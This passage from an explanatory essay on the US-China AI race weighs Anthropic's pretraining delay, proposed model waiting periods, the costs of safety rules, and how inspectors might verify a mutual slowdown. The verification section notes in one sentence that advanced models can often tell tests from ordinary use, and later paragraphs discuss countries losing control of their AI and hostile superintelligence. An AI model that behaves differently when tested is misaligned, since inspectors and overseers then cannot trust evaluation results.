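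The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington thinks *c* is 20 and Beijing thinks it is 5, China will accelerate in the worked example, and an American who assumes that Beijing shares Washington's estimate will misjudge what China will do. Each country may also be unsure of the other's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* models a country that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it won't abuse it, so that the rival doesn't attack first. It considers several ways to make that promise believable, including limiting the country's own future options and making sacrifices in advance. RAND's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that both countries know all the payoffs from the start.

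Each country also contains many players with their own interests. A president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term future, and companies race one another inside each country. An American company could face a prisoner's dilemma with its American competitors even if both governments would rather hold back.

People also may not choose as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

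Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, and people playing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments behave. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so it didn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model, and raising it should have made players more careful. If officials react to a rival's progress in the same way, evidence that the other side is holding back may slow a race more than better estimates of the danger.

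## Whether a lead would be spent on safety, and whether both countries could slow down

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want an American lead partly so that the leader can slow down when AI becomes dangerous. If leaders behave this way, a company that is ahead and worried would give up some of its advantage. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had done so by delaying its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) for at least six weeks.

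### Six weeks

The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

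The six-week delay equals 12 to 23% of that lead over China, but it probably reduced the lead by much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 1% of the American lead. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic put off only one training run, and its staff could keep running experiments and improving the models they already had.

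The six-week delay could still be worthwhile. Nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, so it makes sense to improve security before training one, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay. But giving up 1% of a lead doesn't show that a company would be willing to give up half of it.

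In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still uses China as a reason not to stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", a drawback that people who want a lead for safety reasons seldom mention.

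### What longer waits would cost

Amodei also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. Two groups have estimated the effects.

| Measure | Lifland's median delay to fully automated AI research | Lifland's median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
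|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using their best older model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures also generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

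The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering only to slow to 85 km/h.

The longer wait would be a real sacrifice, but the United States would probably still be ahead afterward. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave the United States 1 to 8.5 months ahead. It would keep more of its lead if Chinese progress depends partly on American models.

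But in September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide it without giving up the American lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for a slowdown of one to two years, so by his own figures, the United States would also need China to slow down, or chip controls that made the lead much longer. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he considers an international agreement likely to be necessary.

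### Who would spend the lead

No single company controls the American lead over China. Anthropic can give up only its lead over its American rivals, and it has strong reasons to keep that lead. Karpf points out that the company has had just two profitable quarters in a row and is advertising a $30 trillion market to investors. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together.

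Coordination would be difficult even among American companies. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warns that if one major developer refuses to join, nearly all the risk remains. Some people also argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

The government could settle this by ordering everyone to slow down, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could do so today with almost no preparation. President Trump has shown little interest. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the opposite of what we would expect from the lead-for-safety argument, since the United States is ahead and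 its president gives that lead as a reason not to slow down.

### The price of safety rules

Whether safety rules would endanger the lead depends on how much they cost. Scott Alexander estimated the cost in "Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China", published on Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which make large AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

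He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. The tests would therefore add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that delays, staff and added complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in all. He added another 1% for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

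Alexander put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, and he equates that with a lead of one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

The 1% is a guess based on a few conversations, and Alexander also considers ten rules that each raise costs by 10%. Together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and cut the advantage to 3.9 to one. By the same reckoning, the United States would lose five to ten months, which is serious, but he argues that chip sales matter more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice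 as much if Washington let China buy advanced chips freely. Ten expensive safety rules would do less damage than unrestricted chip sales, yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China, such as David Sacks, have supported chip sales.

Some rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle into China. Alexander worries more about laws that burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. He thinks China's best chance is to adopt slightly weaker AI faster than the United States does, and that such laws could help it do so.

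Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that laws like SB 53 would give China the lead. It doesn't cover the mandatory wait that Amodei proposed a year later, which would cost little money but could shorten the American lead by months. Alexander also acknowledges that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day.

### What each side would have to check

A slowdown that lasted for years would have to include China, and each government would want proof that the other was complying. First they would have to agree on what counts as slowing down. Leicht mentions limits on what models can do, on how companies use their computing power, and on how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones.

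Some of these limits are easier to check than others. To enforce a limit on ability, inspectors would have to test models that nobody outside the company has seen, and the most advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Computing power is easier to observe, because a large data center needs a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. But the same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so counting them doesn't show how much computing power goes to research. Lifland favors a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. The cap would have to fall over time, because methods improve. If researchers learned to get three times as much out of each chip every year, a cap that was safe in 2027 would permit nine times as much effective computing in 2029.

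To check compliance, Amodei mainly proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who would watch how a company trains its models and also test the results. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators could find out what the chips were doing, which satellites can't. But Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator's report on Anthropic, and few American companies would welcome a Chinese evaluator.

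Inspectors who saw enough to verify a slowdown might also see enough to copy the research. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and American inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed without learning much about how to build better ones. In AI, the methods themselves are secret, and the United States has more of them to lose. Governments might avoid this problem by using inspectors from third countries, or instruments that report only how much computing a data center does and of what kind. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

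An essay from the Toda Peace Institute, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start work on verification before the next big advance, drawing on arms control. The proposal would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body more widely regarded as legitimate than Amodei's coalition. That might make inspections more acceptable to Beijing, but General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so the two leading countries would still have to consent.

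### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi held talks in May 2026 and met again in Washington in September. At the second meeting they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

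On November 10, shortly before a third meeting planned for Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert.

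Chinese officials have been friendlier to talks than to a slowdown. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". Two weeks later, China called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). On that evidence, Beijing is not the only obstacle to a slowdown.

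Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown reflects its rivalry with the United States, especially its fear of economic containment, and may not be permanent. He expects it could change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The incident channel could help change China's position if American officials used it to describe American companies' failures in detail. But they would have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, and Chinese officials might suspect a trick to make China slow down.

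On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His government will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China, both G20 members, already say they want human control, so they could sign such a statement without slowing down. The independent checks could matter more, because a slowdown would also need inspectors.

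### Cheating and second place

Skeptics doubt that any agreement would hold. In January 2026 Amodei was one of them, partly because he saw no real means of enforcement. By September he wanted governments to attempt coordination "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously, but he did not express confidence that it would work.

Skeptics have a good example in the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in the world. The treaty had no inspections, and laboratories are easy to disguise. Today's largest training runs are easier to detect, as missiles are, because they need huge buildings full of chips. But a country could try to spread its training over many smaller sites, or use its permitted chips to look for better methods, and those would be harder to detect.

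Verification can be imperfect, however, as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains much from it. If the United States were eight months ahead when both sides stopped, and China secretly carried on at the present American pace, China would need eight months just to catch up. Inspectors who usually found violations within three months would protect the United States fairly well. But if the United States cheated for three months, its lead would grow to eleven months. A bad inspection system is therefore more dangerous for the country that is behind, although American skeptics usually worry about Chinese cheating.

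China also has less to gain from an agreement that freezes the two countries where they are. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept permanent second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chip controls are an obvious means of pressure, but they give China a reason to sign only if a deal would loosen them, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation.

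Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal in which the group hopes to delay superintelligence until 2040. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

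This fallback answers part of the skeptics' case, because a short American pause that failed would lose the United States only some of its lead. But an American president would have to recognize the failure in time, and Chinese negotiators could keep talking for months while their companies caught up. In RAND's model, mutual restraint is stable only when both sides think the added danger of racing outweighs what they could gain from it, and Trump and Xi have given little sign of thinking so.

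### Builders who come later

According to the "contain and verify" argument, even the winner of a race would face these problems. If the United States built a safe AGI first, other countries would rush to build their own, as in Gwern's scenario, and one of them might lose control of its system or use it for an attack. The United States would need to know what everyone else was building and be able to stop the dangerous projects, or else have defenses strong enough to survive them, and a treaty would depend on much the same things.

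Advocates of racing can reply that the winner would be in a far better position to insist on inspections, and could have its AGI do much of the monitoring. That is plausible if the lead is enormous. With a lead of a few months over a nuclear power, the winner would probably still have to bargain, and racing would have used up time that both sides could have spent developing inspection methods.

Others doubt that defenses would work at all against a hostile superintelligence. The best human chess players have no chance against a good computer, and people defending themselves against a superintelligence might do no better. On that view, either every country has to stop before building superintelligence, or somebody has to build one that the whole world can accept. Defenses could still help against weaker systems, but countries would also need to know what others are building.

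Governments could start on some of this before deciding whether to race. The White House's 2025 plan already calls for location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers, and inspectors could later use the same checks to find out whether either country was hiding a data center.
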